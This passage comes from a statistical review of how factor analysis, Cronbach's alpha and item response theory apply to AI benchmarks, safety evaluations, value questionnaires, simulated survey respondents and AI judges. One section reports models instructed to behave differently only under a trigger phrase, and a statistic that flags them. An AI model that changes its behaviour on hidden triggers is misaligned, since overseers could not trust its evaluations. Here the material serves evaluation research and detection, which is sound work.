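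The predictive result is some evidence for more than one dimension. Three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better, so the result isn't evidence that the economic benchmarks have a dimension of their own. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well. Some of the gain may come from weighting the eleven benchmarks better than a plain average does, which wouldn't require a second ability.

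In Zhu's three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Keeping only one configuration per model, which reduced the data from 96 rows to 89, raised this share to 90.2%. Because removing seven rows changed the share so much, it is weak evidence about how general the models' abilities are.

### A general factor from 19 models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. The core analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five of a set of well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and parallel analysis again kept one factor.

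The test could not have found a second factor here. The second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.48, but the eigenvalues sum to 5 and only about 0.5 of that remained after the first component.

Krakauer's text gives 28 positive correlations for six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs. The correct number is 28 for a different set of eight benchmarks, where the lowest correlation is 0.42. Among the six, a test of coding and a hard test of general knowledge correlate at only 0.04. All the correlations are positive in both sets, but their strength depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes.

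The "fall" in the title refers to a decline over time in the share of variance explained by the first component. On four benchmarks, that share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, as developers began to build models that reason at length or use tools, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

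Seven models are too few to establish much either. The average correlation in the middle group was 0.73, and a single correlation of that size among seven models has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. The better models were also nearing the ceiling on several of these benchmarks, which can weaken the correlations even if the models' abilities have not become more specialized.

Krakauer's evidence for hidden trade-offs has a more basic problem. After subtracting the first component from the 19 models' scores, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concluded that the general factor had obscured trade-offs between specialized abilities.

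Removing the first component produces negative correlations among the remaining scores, whether or not any trade-off exists. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average standardized score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the five benchmarks have equal remaining variance, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

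The variation around that average may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. These correlations could reflect real group factors, but testing that would require many more models.

### Inside a single benchmark

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that the Open LLM Leaderboard summarizes in one score. The data cover 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, but individual correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Parallel analysis kept five factors.

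This is fairly good evidence that BIG-Bench Hard isn't strictly unidimensional. It doesn't mean that the benchmark is more varied than Zhu's whole leaderboard, where the same method found only one factor, because parallel analysis can detect much smaller factors with thousands of models than with 96. Each column is still an average over many questions, so the analysis can't show whether the questions within a subtask all measure the same thing.

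One of the five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns argues that ordinary factor models leave out model size, so its effect appears to be an ability. Kearns's alternative lets size influence the factors directly. It produced three large factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion.

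Kearns's results don't support that explanation. Unlike the old model, the new one includes size and uses transformed scores. The transformation allows for guessing and stretches out differences near the bottom and top of the scale. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The transformation had therefore already split the dominant factor before size was added.

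The split doesn't rule out a general ability either. All three factors rise with model size, so they are probably correlated, and a broader factor could explain those correlations. How an analysis divides variance among correlated factors also depends partly on mathematical conventions the analyst chooses.

Kearns makes a better case for including model size as a variable than for treating the general factor as an illusion. If larger models have more general ability, a measure of that ability should track size. Controlling for size would then remove some of the ability along with the supposed confounding, just as controlling for years of schooling would remove some real differences in knowledge.

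### Predicting unseen tasks from single answers

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers that 65 AI models each gave to 109,564 individual items from 163 tasks. They compared an item response model with a single ability to one with a general factor and further abilities. They fitted both to the answers of 55 AI models, then tried to predict how the other ten would do on tasks where they had seen none of those ten models' answers.

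After each AI model answered 16 questions chosen to suit it, the version with several abilities predicted its accuracy on 112 unseen tasks to within 7 percentage points on average. We would expect a few answers to predict performance on other tasks this well if there is a strong general factor.

The additional abilities helped most when more answers were available. When every AI model received the same selected questions, the single-ability version did about as well with up to 32 questions but fell behind with more. This is evidence against a single ability across all 163 tasks, but it doesn't show which of the 27 benchmarks in the collection each measure a single ability. The main analysis also left out models built for extended reasoning.

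### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues carried out the most detailed item-level study. They used the answers of 4,287 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard:

- MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects;
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions;
- MATH, a set of difficult school mathematics problems;
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions;
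- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, two collections of reasoning tasks.

The benchmarks contain about 20,700 items, too many for one factor model. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of items from each benchmark and fitted six competing factor structures to the tetrachoric correlations between the items. They repeated this 400 times with different items so that the results would not depend on a few unusual ones.

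They also ran two checks that factor studies seldom include. First, they shuffled the items among the six benchmarks and fitted the structures again. If a structure still fits well after shuffling, its fit depends little on which items actually belong to which benchmark. Second, they used the structures to predict answers that they had held back. The last column of the table gives the chance that a structure rates a right answer as more likely to be right than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

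| Structure | CFI | CFI after shuffling | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

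The six benchmarks clearly don't measure unrelated abilities, because a structure that assumes they do fits the data by far the worst. That structure still predicts held-out answers very well, because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict them, whether or not the benchmarks are related. Good prediction of this kind therefore can't show how abilities on different benchmarks are connected.

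Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, in which every item depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for its benchmark. This model fits better than the simpler ones and predicts as well as any other. Letting the benchmark factors correlate improves the fit again but makes the predictions much worse, which suggests that the extra flexibility fits chance patterns in the data.

The structure with six correlated factors also predicts poorly, even though it includes the structure with six unrelated factors as a special case. Difficulty in estimating the correlated structures may therefore explain some of their poor predictions.

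The shuffled items weaken the case for the bifactor model. Before rounding, its CFI is 0.083 higher than that of the one-factor model, and it is still 0.037 higher when shuffling has made the benchmark labels meaningless. Nearly half of the advantage therefore comes from the bifactor model's flexibility or from similarities between items that are unrelated to their benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in data from people, and that nobody has established whether they do so for language models.

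The comparison also bears on whether each benchmark is unidimensional. In the structure with six correlated factors, every item depends only on its own benchmark's factor, so each benchmark is unidimensional by definition. In the bifactor model, items from one benchmark can depend on the general factor and the benchmark's factor in different proportions. The bifactor model's better fit suggests that some benchmarks are not unidimensional, but again nearly half of the advantage remains after shuffling. To settle this for one benchmark, researchers would need to fit rival structures to many more of its items.

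### Correlated errors that remain

None of the six structures reaches the usual CFI threshold of 0.95, and the highest value is 0.89. Five of them, including the model with only a general factor, meet the usual standard for RMSEA, so a researcher who reported RMSEA alone could have defended almost any of the six.

Hardy and colleagues reply that researchers developed these thresholds for a few hundred test takers, and that with thousands of AI models even trivial errors can make a structure look wrong. That is a fair objection to fixed cutoffs, but the remaining errors aren't trivial. Observed correlations typically differ from those the bifactor model implies by about 0.11, and even the most flexible structure is typically off by about 0.10.

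To locate the problem, Hardy and colleagues estimated how strongly the errors of each pair of items would correlate if the model allowed them to. They averaged these estimates over the repeated samples so that a pattern between two benchmarks would stand out even though the items changed from sample to sample.

Correlated errors remained under every structure. Items from different benchmarks were generally more strongly related than the structures implied. The clearest exception was MuSR and IFEval, whose items were less strongly related than expected. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training improve instruction following but harm the looser reasoning that MuSR requires.

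These estimates can't show why two questions have a leftover correlation. The questions might overlap in content, or both might depend on something other than the intended abilities. Hardy and colleagues give the example of models that differ in how well they follow a required answer format. Scores on questions that depend on this would correlate even among models with the same knowledge and reasoning ability.

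These positive correlations, like those between reading questions about the same passage, make alpha overstate the general factor's share of the total score, but not necessarily the total's repeatability.

### The effect of who submitted a model

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in benchmark scores among features of the benchmarks and models. Differences between the benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, accounted for 43%. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for 8.6%, its architecture for 4.2%, and its type of tuning and deployment for 1.9%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these features and from unexplained differences. Contributors still accounted for more of the variance than architectures when the researchers used finer or coarser categories.

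Without the 43% due to the benchmarks, which doesn't affect how models rank, the contributor's share rises to about 15%. This share is not simply noise, because contributors choose training data and methods, and some choose better than others. But "contributor" here means a user account combined with information about whether the model and its base model are still available, so the category mixes several possible causes.

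If a contributor's methods raise scores on all six benchmarks, that contributor's models will also strengthen the general factor in a factor study without adding much independent evidence for it.

Hardy and colleagues then estimated the general factor, adjusting for contributors, model size and tuning. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard, so the broad order was similar. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Some of this change may come from the adjustments rather than from errors in the leaderboard, since a different statistical model would produce a different ranking.

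### Rival explanations of the general factor

A general factor describes how scores differ between models, but not why. One broad ability could produce it, but so could a wide spread of models, differences in size and computing power, training data, or a shared test format. Several of these may contribute at once.

Including both old and new models in a sample is enough to create a strong general factor. Suppose scores on five benchmarks are uncorrelated within each of two generations of models, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the newer generation averages 20 points higher on every benchmark. If the sample has equal numbers from each generation, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.80 and the first component explains 84% of the variance, even though neither generation has a general factor on its own.

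The obvious way to test whether release date matters is to compare models released at about the same time. Krakauer instead removed the average improvement over time, which lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations were still positive, so the spread of release dates doesn't seem to fully explain them, at least among those 19 models. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so it's unclear from Zhu's data whether release date matters a little or a lot.

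Adjusting for date can also remove real differences in capability, since newer models may score higher because they are more capable. The adjustment suits a buyer choosing between current models, but it can't show that the progress from older models was an illusion.

Model size is closely linked to the general factor. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, a tenfold increase in the number of parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. It raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52 and changed the factors specific to the other five benchmarks by at most 0.13. Size therefore seems to affect scores mostly through whatever the benchmarks have in common.

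Size explains only part of the correlation between subtasks. When Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Training compute is harder to study because developers often keep it secret, and Zhu could find figures for only 58 configurations. Removing the effect of release date from their scores lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap, but the result may also just reflect how unstable these shares are in small samples.

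A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, and models of one size on different data. If benchmark scores correlated only when size varied, size would be the likely cause. If they also correlated among models of equal size and training compute, something else would have to explain that correlation.

Shared training data is another common suggestion. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This explanation works only if models differ in the amount or quality of their data and better data helps on many benchmarks at once, because identical data could not explain why some models score higher than others. The contributor effect is consistent with this explanation, but also with differences in tuning or computing power.

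Some developers may also have trained their models on material that resembles many popular benchmarks. As with leaked answers, a lead gained this way should disappear on new questions about the same subjects. If the lead remained, better general training or a broader ability would be a more plausible explanation.

In the six benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, the reliability of the benchmark-specific factors differed by test format. After the bifactor model separated out the general factor, the specific factors for the four multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR) had reliabilities of only 0.25 to 0.29. The specific factors for IFEval and MATH, where models have to write their own answers, had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62.

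One possible reason is that the general factor is partly an ability to handle multiple-choice questions. That factor would then account for much of what those four benchmarks have in common and leave little for their specific factors. Hardy and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the tasks in IFEval and MATH are more clearly defined. Guessing also adds noise to multiple-choice answers. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same questions with and without answer choices. If scores on different subjects in the same format correlated more strongly than scores on the same subject in different formats, format would be a large part of the general factor.

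One broad ability remains a reasonable explanation for the correlations, but they can't confirm it. A more direct test is to train copies of several models on one skill, such as competition mathematics, and compare them with copies without that training on new questions in other subjects and more than one format. Researchers would have to repeat this with several kinds of training, because practicing one narrow skill might not raise a general ability even if it exists.

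The leaderboard allows a rough, uncontrolled version of this comparison. Some models use a chat template, which formats the input as a conversation and usually means the model was trained to follow instructions. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, these models scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, though the MuSR estimate was unstable. This looks more like a change in particular skills than a rise in one general ability. But developers chose which models to train this way, so those models may already have differed from the others.

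## Alpha in safety evaluations, value questionnaires and AI judging

Scores on capability benchmarks usually correlate, but there is less reason to expect safety scores to do so. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons without addressing its tendency to flatter or deceive users. If these behaviours are unrelated, a safety score that adds them up is like the checklist of stressful events, and a low alpha is not a defect.

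The total can still mislead even when it is repeatable. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items on each of the three behaviours. Model A passes all the flattery and deception items but only 70 of the weapons items, while Model B passes 90 items on each behaviour. Both pass 90% overall, although Model A helps with weapons three times as often. The remedy is to report each behaviour separately, whatever the value of alpha.

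### Which safety benchmarks agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal or bias, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. The correlations were often weak for safety concepts. Two benchmarks can define a concept differently and both definitions can be reasonable, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

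Measurement error could also weaken the correlations. If the errors on two benchmarks are independent, Spearman's correction removes this effect by dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which alpha can estimate. If two bias benchmarks correlate at 0.45 and both have a reliability of 0.60, their true-score correlation would be 0.75, so noise would explain much of the disagreement. If both have a reliability of 0.90, the true-score correlation would be only 0.50, and the benchmarks probably measure different things.

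Strong correlations between safety scores may simply reflect general capability. According to Desai and colleagues, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. Desai and colleagues give the example of accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Its rankings agree more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A high alpha for BBQ would not show that it measures social bias, since differences in reasoning ability could make its items covary.

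Not every safety benchmark follows capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared safety scores for AI agents with capability scores on 18 models. In the main pattern of variation, the capability scores moved together, and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, moved weakly in the opposite direction. When the analysis used ranks instead of scores, parallel analysis kept no factors. The paper sensibly does not infer a general safety factor, though 18 models are too few to rule one out. An apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and another safety test had shown up in a smaller set of models but disappeared in these 18.

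### Strictness and safety

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to about 5,000 items in eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01).

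The results for strictness show how badly alpha can guide the design of a safety score. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. If we take −0.72 for both of these correlations, a score that averages the three benchmarks has the following standardized alphas:

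| Score | Standardized alpha |
|---|---|
| All three benchmarks, with their usual scoring | −0.87 |
| OR-Bench-Hard removed | 0.94 |
| OR-Bench-Hard reversed, so that refusing harmless requests earns points | 0.91 |

A developer who wanted a high alpha would remove OR-Bench-Hard, and a model that refused every request would then get a perfect score. The three remaining benchmarks consistently measure strictness. Whether making a model stricter also makes it safer depends on how strict it already is.

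The contextual-harm factor is less convincing. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only two of the eight that score answers by text matching, so a model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both. Desai and colleagues likewise found that scores sometimes agree more closely between benchmarks with a similar design than between benchmarks about the same concept.

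Refusal alone comes closer to being a single trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed individual items from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found a first eigenvalue about seven times the second. This is better evidence of a dominant factor than of strict unidimensionality, although the paper calls it strong evidence of unidimensionality. The paper also accepts that differences between types of harm probably remain.

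It also concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. Correlations between models can't establish this, but the paper cites more direct evidence from research on models' internal activity, where a single direction seems to control refusal. Alpha would therefore be easier to interpret for a set of refusal items than for a broad safety score.

These four studies base their conclusions on correlations, factor analysis and item response models rather than on alpha. The closest figure to a reliability estimate for a broad safety score is the generalizability coefficient in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which is very imprecise.

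### When failures are rare

Alpha depends on differences between test takers, and serious safety failures may be so rare that hardly any differences appear. Suppose ten items ask for help with a weapon. Of 50 models, 49 refuse every time and one always complies. Each model gets the same score on all ten items, so alpha is 1. Without the model that complies, every score is the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and alpha is undefined.

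Less extreme cases also cause trouble. In the next table, half of the models fail three times as often as the other half. Each model has the same chance of failing every item, so alpha equals the reliability apart from sampling error:

| Failure rates of the two halves | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 100 | 0.87 |
| 0.5% and 1.5% | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% and 1.5% | 1,000 | 0.72 |

With the lower failure rates, reaching an alpha of 0.90 would take about 3,600 items. Alpha is lower still if models fail some items more often than others, because that limits how strongly right-or-wrong items can correlate.

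Saturated capability benchmarks have the same problem, but a difference of one percentage point matters more in safety evaluations. Out of a million dangerous requests, a model that fails 1.5% of the time would comply with 10,000 more than a model that fails 0.5% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the failure rate itself, with a binomial confidence interval.

Rare failures are also a reason to be cautious about shortening safety tests. After removing items on which the models did not differ, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that about ten items, chosen to suit each model, could reproduce its score on several of the benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. That is useful for estimating the overall score, but the method favours items that separate many models, so it could easily skip the one request that only a single model handles dangerously.

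Another statistic from the same study, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is given its overall ability, is more useful for finding such a model. The researchers instructed models to be extremely cautious, but only in their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The statistic caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. Alpha describes the whole group, so it can't detect an individual model like this.

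### Ten values, two groups of respondents

*Value Portrait* gives models a separate score for each of ten values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. Its alphas, which range from 0.76 to 0.96, were calculated from AI models' answers, although people's answers determined which items went into each score.

The researchers collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice columnist or Reddit users, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. A reply became an item for a value if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.3 or more with their scores on that value.

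The alphas are computed from a score table in which each row is a language model that rated how similar the replies were to its own thoughts. The researchers tested 44 models, but the paper doesn't state how many models or items each alpha is based on. The alphas suggest that models differ fairly consistently in how they rate each set of replies.

They are much weaker evidence that those differences concern the ten values. A model might give a high rating to a reply that appeals to power-seeking people because the reply sounds confident. The correlations with people's values can't rule this out, because nobody has shown that the items work the same way in models as they do in people.

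Some replies may also have passed the selection by luck. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value has about a 4% chance of correlating with it at 0.3 or more in either direction. With 520 replies and ten values, chance alone would produce about 220 such correlations, and the researchers found 549.

The high alphas could come from a general tendency to agree. On the benchmark's personality items, which use the same six-point scale, one version of Mistral Small averaged between 1.9 and 2.4 on all five traits, while a DeepSeek model averaged between 3.7 and 4.3. If such a tendency made any two ratings correlate at 0.20, any fifty ratings would have an alpha of 0.93, whatever they were about. Meyer and colleagues found that a similar tendency explained much of the apparent consistency in other questionnaires.

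*Value Portrait* corrects its final value scores for this by subtracting each model's average rating over all items. Its description of alpha doesn't mention the subtraction, so the alphas may have been calculated from uncorrected ratings. A simple check would be to calculate alpha for random sets of replies of the same size. If those alphas were also around 0.9, the published ones would not be evidence that the items measure particular values.

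### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also use AI models to imitate survey respondents. The test takers are then simulated people, and one model writes all their answers.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, used this method to repeat a 2005 study in which 270 working Americans answered questions about retirement. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, played people from a national survey. One version of the prompt gave it three facts about each person: age, gender and country. Another version gave seven, including education and income. The fullest version also included the person's answers to other survey questions, 465 on average. The alphas were:

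| Scale | Real people | Three facts | Seven facts | Full survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the future | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge of retirement planning | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Tolerance of financial risk | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Retirement saving | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Judged by alpha alone, seven facts produce the best imitation of real people. To see why, Garzón and colleagues examined how strongly the items correlated with each other and how much the answers to each item varied. On the six questions about the future, the average correlation between items was 0.25 with seven facts and 0.15 with full survey answers. The average item variance was 0.65 with seven facts and 1.21 with full survey answers.

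The people simulated from seven facts were therefore more alike, but the differences between them were more consistent across all six questions. Perhaps Qwen inferred a type of person from the few facts, such as a careful professional, and answered every question as that type would. The 267 people simulated from seven facts gave only 151 different sets of answers to the six questions, compared with 244 from the 270 people simulated from full survey answers.

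The stronger correlations raise alpha. Smaller variances alone would not, because halving the spread of every item leaves alpha unchanged. On the risk questions, item variance was slightly higher with seven facts than with full survey answers (1.26 against 1.19), and alpha was higher because the average correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.29. Very similar answers can also lower alpha. With only three facts, the simulated people barely differed, the items about the future correlated at just 0.04, and alpha fell sharply.

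Garzón and colleagues did not have the individual answers from the 2005 study, so they compared variances between two kinds of simulation. Another part of their work compares simulated people directly with real ones, using answers from a European survey. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the people simulated from demographic facts gave the correct answer, €2,420, while real people made various mistakes.

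A realistic alpha is poor evidence that a simulation is realistic. Although its alphas were realistic, the seven-fact simulation also failed to reproduce the main result of the 2005 study, that people's savings depended on how knowledge, risk tolerance and thinking about the future combined. There was no significant interaction between these in its data. An interaction did appear in the simulation with full survey answers, despite its lower alphas, but the pattern differed from the original.

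### What KR-20 measures when an AI model is the judge

Zhu shows that KR-20 doesn't measure the reliability of an AI model that grades answers. KR-20 is calculated from a table with a row for each graded answer and a column for each checklist point. The model has no row or column of its own because it produced every entry.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own checklist of ten elements. For example, an answer about refrigerators might need to mention that the coolant circulates through a closed loop. Each answer contained a random selection of the elements, and often a misleading sentence in place of a missing element, so Zhu knew the correct verdicts in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which elements were present, and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers.

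Claude was wrong on 4.72% of the elements, almost always by being too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and would have been 0.523 for a judge that made no mistakes, so the coefficient doesn't show that Claude is a mediocre judge.

The close match was partly a coincidence. If Claude had made errors at random, at the same rates, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. Its errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the elements covary more and brought KR-20 back up. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients, −0.07 to 0.07, is also consistent with a modest effect of Claude's errors.

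In simulations, Zhu varied both the answers and the judge's error rate. Each simulated answer contained some proportion of the ten elements, drawn from a range centred on one half. If the range has width s, any two elements have a covariance of s²/12. A judge that gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently of the others, reduces this covariance to

c = (1 − 2e)² × s²/12

Each element still has a variance of 0.25, so for ten elements

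KR-20 = 10c / (0.25 + 9c)

Suppose the error rate stays at 4.72%. If the proportions are all equal, the answers differ only by chance and the formula gives zero. If the proportions run from 0.1 to 0.9, it gives 0.68. This accounts for the values of 0.01 to 0.68 in Zhu's simulations.

The formula also shows that KR-20 alone is not enough to calculate a judge's error rate. A judge with 10% errors and answers spread over a range of 0.6 has the same c (0.0192) and the same KR-20 (0.45) as a judge with 20% errors and a range of 0.8.

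### How a biased judge can get a high coefficient

These formulas assume that errors are independent, so a consistent bias can produce a high KR-20 even when the answers don't differ in quality.

Suppose each element has a 50% chance of being in any answer, independently of the other elements. The correct verdicts then have a KR-20 of about zero. Half of the answers are in a polished style, and the judge accepts 80% of the missing elements in those, but makes no mistakes on the plain ones. Polished answers now pass on 90% of the elements and plain ones on 50%. The covariance between elements is 0.04 and each has a variance of 0.21, so

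KR-20 = 10 × 0.04 / (0.21 + 9 × 0.04) = 0.70

The judge gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, and alpha would be about zero without those errors. But adding one mark to every answer on every criterion wouldn't change alpha.

Giving several judges the same answers removes the effect of the answer set from the comparison. Zhu reports that Feuer and colleagues (2025) compared the alphas of four judges in this way. But the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate, since the biased judge in the example above would have a higher alpha than a perfect one.

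### Repeated verdicts and reworded prompts

Other researchers have built tables in which the columns are runs or prompts instead of checklist elements. Each design answers a different question:

| What changes between columns | What a high coefficient suggests |
|---|---|
| The checklist element | The elements rank the answers similarly |
| The run, with the same prompt | The judge would repeat its verdicts |
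| The wording of the prompt | The verdicts don't depend much on these changes of wording |

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) measured how consistently language models judge answers across repeated runs. Three small models picked the best of five answers to each of 55 questions from three benchmarks, 100 times per question at each of five temperatures. The researchers treated the repetitions as items and calculated omega, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at the four higher temperatures. At temperature 0, omega was exactly 1 because every repetition gave the same verdict.

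A coefficient of 1 here means only that the judge repeats its judgments. A judge that always chose the longest answer would also get 1. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty similarly warn that identical outputs don't guarantee a sound judgment.

The values below 1 are hard to interpret. The verdicts are letters from A to E, and the researchers shuffled their order for each question, so any conversion of the letters to numbers is arbitrary. There were also more repetitions than questions, which makes factor estimates unstable. If all repetitions load equally, an omega of 0.70 for the sum of 100 repetitions implies that any two correlate at only about 0.02. That seems far too low for a judge at a temperature of 0.25, so these problems may have distorted the results.

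*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* varies the prompt instead. Each judge rates the same material with the original prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The analysis uses the graded response model, a version of item response theory for ratings with several levels. The model assumes each answer has one underlying quality, and gives each prompt its own slope and thresholds between ratings.

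This can show whether trivial changes to a prompt affect how a judge uses the rating scale. But the four prompts are nearly the same, so their columns may be nearly identical, which makes a high reliability easier to reach. If the judge prefers polished answers under all four prompts, the model's estimates of quality will partly reflect polish.

Zhu proposes a similar study that uses three wordings of the grading instruction and analyses the results with generalizability theory. In simulations, a judge that always gave the same verdict for a given wording had an average coefficient of 0.87, whereas repeating a single wording would have given 1. Three wordings are too few to estimate the variance due to wording precisely, since the estimates were typically off by about as much as the true value.

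### Checking against correct verdicts

None of these designs can detect a bias that is the same in every column, because it becomes part of the true score. To find it, evaluators need data from outside the table, such as human ratings or gold labels (verdicts known to be correct).

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* separately compares the range and overall distribution of the judge's quality estimates with those from human ratings. The paper suggests that a similar range with a different distribution can indicate leniency. But if the model is fitted to each judge separately, its thresholds can absorb a uniform increase in ratings and leave the quality estimates unchanged. Comparing distributions also ignores which answer received which estimate, so a judge that ranked all the answers in reverse order could still match the human distribution perfectly.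 Evaluators should also compare the ratings answer by answer.

A team that has the correct verdicts (gold labels) can count the judge's mistakes directly. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge accepts missing elements, how often it rejects elements that are present, and KR-20 for both the correct verdicts and the judge's verdicts. Where correct verdicts are expensive, a team can do this for a sample of the answers. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Claude's 85 errors, so whoever wrote the checklist would know which lines to rewrite first.
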